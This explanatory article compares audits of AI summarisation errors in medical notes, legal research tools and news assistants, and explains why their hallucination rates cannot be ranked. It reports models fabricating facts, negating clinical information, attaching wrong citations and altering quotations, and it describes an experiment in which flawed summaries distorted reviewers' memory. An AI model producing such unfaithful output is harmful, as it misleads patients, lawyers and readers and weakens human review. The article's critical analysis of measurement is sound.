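| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 77 percent of the major errors. Someone who checked the notes only for hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

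About 43 percent of the hallucinations were fabrications, or unsupported additions. Another 30 percent were negations of clinically relevant information. The researchers found negations the most worrying because a colleague who reads a note without the transcript can't tell whether the note is right. They didn't test whether the notes were medically correct.

The 1.47 percent is an average over 18 experiments with 25 notes each, most of which tested a different prompt or procedure. One experiment used notes written by clinicians, so the total of 450 apparently includes 25 that no model wrote. The notes contained 9 hallucinations with one prompt and 54 when GPT-4 had to extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write from the list. The two best prompts produced one and two major hallucinations.

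Those best results may be optimistic because the team revised its prompts after seeing how earlier ones performed on the same transcripts. All the researchers also worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts came from the company's product.

### The same model at 42 percent

GPT-4 looks far worse in a second audit. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports on its summaries of 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Only a third of the summaries had no errors, while 42 percent contained hallucinations, 10 percent contained inaccuracies and 47 percent left out relevant information.

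Most of the difference between 1.47 and 42 percent could come from the unit of counting. The notes in the first audit averaged 29 sentences. If errors were independent, about 35 percent of those notes would contain a hallucination, or as many as 42 percent if no note had more than one. The two audits used different records and different rules, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 did equally well in both, but the headline figures alone aren't evidence that it did better in one than in the other.

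The severity ratings are also hard to compare. The emergency summaries had a mean harm score of 0.57 out of 7, and only three errors scored 4 or more, the level for potential permanent harm. These low scores are compatible with the 44 percent rated "major", because an error can change a patient's treatment without being likely to injure anyone.

### Additions and contradictions in discharge instructions

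*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) separates the kinds of error more clearly. Models wrote discharge instructions from the section of a real hospital record that describes the patient's stay. Clinicians who didn't know which model had written each text then marked the errors. They found 29 in the output of Llama 3.1 8B, of which 21 were unsupported, 8 contradicted the source and none was an "incorrect fact".

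The researchers then tried to reduce the errors. A detector flagged suspicious passages, the model revised them, and further training taught the model to prefer the revised versions. This lowered the total from 29 to 15. Unsupported additions fell from 21 to 7, while contradictions stayed at 8. These are small counts, but a developer who saw only the 48 percent reduction in the total would not know that contradictions of the record had not decreased.

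Training on instructions written by clinicians, however, raised the total to 57, of which 50 were unsupported additions. The cause is probably the same as with the BBC articles in XSum, since clinicians know things about a patient that aren't in this section of the record.

### The hospital tool reported at 12 percent

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on a summarising tool built into the patient records of a seven-hospital health system. A program split 671 summaries into 40,452 small claims and flagged 11.79 percent of them as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

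Flagged claims can include contradictions and false alarms as well as inventions, so the flags do not show that the tool "fabricated" nearly one in eight clinical facts, as Yesil Science concludes. The researchers compared the flagging program with physicians' judgements on 295 claims and found 96.95 percent agreement, or nine disagreements. If the program erred at the same rate elsewhere, the true hallucination rate would be about 9 percent if all nine were false alarms, or about 15 percent if all nine were missed hallucinations. Even that range is too narrow, because the 295 claims came from only five summaries.

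The result also depends on what counts as the source. On average, the tool used 5.8 percent of the notes available for a patient. A summary could be faithful to those notes and still list a medication that was stopped according to a later note. A checker would find that error with the whole record, but not with only the notes the tool had used.

Running the tool again often gave a different summary. Of 385 regenerated pairs, 37.9 percent had the same meaning. Some differences may be harmless choices about what to include, but a doctor who checks one version can't assume the next will be equally reliable.

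### A score that became a percentage

*Faithful by Design*, the clinical trial study mentioned earlier, also included a small human audit. The models had to summarise trial records for doctors, patients or health insurers, using only the record. One annotator rated 51 output pairs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (full faithfulness). The average was lowest for unsupported claims, at 1.55. It was 2.29 for factual accuracy, which covered the numbers in the results, and 2.73 for the handling of statistical claims.

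NeuronFeed's *New benchmark reveals AI models hallucinate* turned this mean score of 1.55 into a hallucination rate of 45 percent, which the study doesn't report. The mean doesn't determine a rate. It would be 1.55 if 45 percent of the outputs scored 1 and the rest scored 2, but also if about 73 percent scored 1 and the rest scored 3. So 45 percent is the lowest share of clear violations that fits the mean. A single annotator's judgement of 51 outputs is also weak evidence for any rate.

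The automatic entailment score did not help find these claims. Its correlation with the annotator's ratings for unsupported claims was −0.06. The reason is probably the mismatch in length between a single sentence and a whole trial record. The entailment model gave low scores to nearly everything, with averages of 0.16 to 0.25 for the three language models, which left little room to separate good claims from bad ones. *Faithful by Design* instead explains that a plausible claim can get a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. That explanation is doubtful, because a working entailment model should label such a claim neutral.

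### When the patient's record is wrong

All these audits check a summary against a record, so they can't find errors already in the record. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested how models handle such errors by adding one false recommendation to real discharge summaries. In an example from HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the false advice for a patient with a bleeding oesophagus was to "drink cold milk". Across more than a million prompts, the nine models tested often repeated such advice.

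A summary that includes the milk recommendation is faithful to the record, so the consultation audit would count it as error-free, but it could be dangerous. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, one of the researchers suggests that hospitals use the data set as a stress test to measure how often a model passes on a falsehood. This test would complement a faithfulness audit but couldn't replace one, because a model could do well by dropping any recommendation it didn't recognise, including correct ones.

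### Correct law, wrong citation

Legal research tools search a database of cases and statutes and cite what they find. A lawyer needs the statement of law to be right and also needs the cited case to support it, because a court will want to see the authority. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, judged the two separately. They put about 200 questions to commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and coded the answers by hand:

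| | The citation supports it | The citation does not support it | No citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Accurate | Hallucination | Incomplete |
| **Incorrect** | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |

Refusals also counted as incomplete. The unusual case, in the middle cell of the top row, would include a tool that says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*. The statement is true, but *Miranda* concerns the rights of suspects during police questioning. *Obergefell v. Hodges* established the right to same-sex marriage. Like the claim about Belfast in the news summary, the statement is a factual hallucination when measured against its source, which here is the document it cites.

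An answer that states the law correctly but cites the wrong case would get full marks from a tester who checked only whether the answer was correct. But a lawyer who copied it into a brief would embarrass themselves in court, and one who checked the citation would have to find the right case from scratch. A wrong citation also removes the main advantage of a sourced answer, which is that readers can verify it without already knowing the law.

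An answer can also agree with its source and still be wrong. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The citation supports the claim, since *Casey* did set out that standard, but the Supreme Court overruled the case in 2022. Checking the answer only against *Casey* would not reveal that it was out of date.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, each hallucinated on about 17 percent of the questions. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, did so on about 33 percent. Ask Practical Law AI was less useful than Lexis+ AI because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions, and more than 40 percent of its remaining answers were hallucinations. The researchers tested the tools in 2024, and the vendors may have changed them since. The rates also combine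 incorrect statements of law with faulty citations, so without a breakdown they don't show whether a tool needs better documents or better use of the ones it finds.

### Misquotations and wrong facts in the news

In a study published in February 2025, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them 100 questions about the news. BBC journalists reviewed the answers and found significant problems in 51 percent of them. Nineteen percent of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. The assistants also attributed quotations to BBC articles, and 13 percent of these differed from the original or did not appear in the article.

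The last two figures don't show that wrong facts were more common than misquotations, because one is a share of answers and the other a share of quotations. The two kinds of error also need different checks. Suppose an article quotes a minister as saying "We hope to cut waiting times", and an assistant changes the quotation to "We will cut waiting times". Comparing the two quotations reveals the error. It remains an error even if waiting times later fall, because the minister never made the promise.

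An answer can be factually wrong and still match its source. For example, ChatGPT and Copilot produced answers in which Rishi Sunak was still in office after he had left. An old news story would support that claim, so someone who checked the answer only against the cited page could miss the error.

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October 2025. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent. Of all the answers, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. Since these two figures add up to 51 percent, at least 6 percent of the answers had both.

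Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, so the figure is not a rate of false answers. The second audit used different questions and many more languages and news organisations, so the drop from 51 to 45 percent doesn't show that assistants had improved since February.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table sets the audits side by side.

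| Audit | Checked against | Unit | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Consultation transcript | Sentence | Doctors | 1.47% hallucinated |
| Kornblith | Emergency visit record | Summary | Human reviewers | 42% with a hallucination |
| Hospital tool, as reported by Yesil Science | Patient record | Small claim | Program | 11.79% flagged |
| *Faithful by Design* | Trial record | Output | One annotator | 1.55 out of 3 for unsupported claims |
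| Magesh and colleagues | The law and the cited documents | Answer | Researchers | 17 to 33% hallucinated |
| BBC | BBC articles and known facts | Answer | Journalists | 51% with a significant problem |
| European Broadcasting Union | Cited sources and known facts | Answer | Journalists | 45% with a significant problem |

Ranking these audits by the last column would mean very little, because they counted different things. The 1.47 percent for doctors' notes is a share of sentences, and it would be somewhere near 35 percent if the doctors had counted notes instead. The news figures include poor sourcing and missing context, which the medical audits don't count. The European Broadcasting Union's 45 percent, which is the share of answers with any significant problem, matches the 45 percent in NeuronFeed's headline only by coincidence, since NeuronFeed misread a score.

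Error rates measured in the same unit still may not be comparable, because some tasks are harder than others. A legal question written to expose mistakes is harder than a routine one, and summarizing a ten-minute conversation accurately is easier than summarizing years of hospital notes. Raw error counts also depend on length, since a text that includes more can contain more errors. In the study of discharge instructions, clinicians marked 36 errors in GPT-5's texts and 29 in those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but they rated GPT-5's texts as more relevant.

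Comparisons within one audit are safer than comparisons between audits because the source, the rules and the judges stay the same. Asgari and colleagues could show that one prompt caused more errors than another, and Magesh and colleagues could show that Westlaw's tool hallucinated more than Lexis+ AI on their questions. These results can't be used to compare the size of the problem in a hospital with its size in a law firm.

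### Human review and the memory experiment

Hospitals and police forces usually expect a person to correct the AI summaries they use. That person often witnessed the events, like a doctor approving a note of their own consultation. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested how a wrong summary affects such a person's memory.

In the study described in SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), participants watched a short animation in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in half of the design and a yield sign in the other half. 24 to 48 hours later, participants read a summary that gave either the right sign or the wrong one, then answered 12 two-choice questions. The analysis included 328 people.

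Among participants who read an accurate summary, 83.6 percent chose the right sign, compared with 44.8 percent of those who read a misleading one. Participants still remembered other things well, and 96.6 percent knew whether it had been day or night. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that the results did not depend on whether participants were told that an AI had written the summary or on how much they trusted AI.

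The misleading summary didn't cause the whole 39-point gap, since an accurate summary also reminds people of the right answer. The 44.8 percent is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the margin of error is around 8 points if about half of the participants read the misleading version. The summary may have filled a gap in memory for some people who never noticed the sign, rather than overwriting what they remembered, but a reviewer misled in either way would still approve a false statement.

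The researchers themselves had put the wrong sign into the summaries, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model's own mistakes mislead people. In a separate test, they asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 summaries of the animations. All 20 contained errors, 60 percent added things that weren't in the video, and 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. A witness would probably notice that the collision was missing, but is more likely to accept a wrong road sign.

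Being sceptical of AI summaries doesn't seem to protect readers much from their influence. *First Impressions* (2026) studied people who read AI summaries alongside user reviews. Most said they preferred the reviews, but the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they judged it to be.

Reviewers may also check less when a draft reads well. In a trial with 100 hospital admissions, described in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review), junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones. But the senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, respondents said they checked an average of 70 percent of AI outputs line by line. Those who trusted the output more checked it less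 completely.

This makes it harder to interpret studies in which doctors report the errors themselves. epocrates (2026), a medical reference service, describes one such study of AI-written hospital summaries, which concluded that these systems may carry "minimal safety risk". That may be true, but doctors can report only the errors they notice.

Human review is still useful. The doctors in the consultation audit found 191 hallucinations because they compared every sentence with a transcript, whereas the participants in the memory experiment had only their memory of a video they had watched a day or two before. A reviewer should therefore have the transcript or recording open while reading the summary, and an eyewitness should write down what they remember before seeing the summary.
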